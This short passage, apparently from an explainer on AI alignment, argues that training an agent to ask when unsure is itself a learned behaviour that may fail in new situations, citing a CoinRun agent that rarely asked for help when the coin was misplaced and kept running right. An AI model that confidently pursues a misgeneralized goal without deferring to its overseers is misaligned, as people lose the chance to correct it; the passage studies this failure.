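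Designers could also train an agent to ask when it is unsure. But asking would also be a learned behavior that has to work in unfamiliar situations, and the agent would have to be unsure at the right moments. Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun agent rarely asked when it saw a misplaced coin, presumably because it was confident that it should keep running right.
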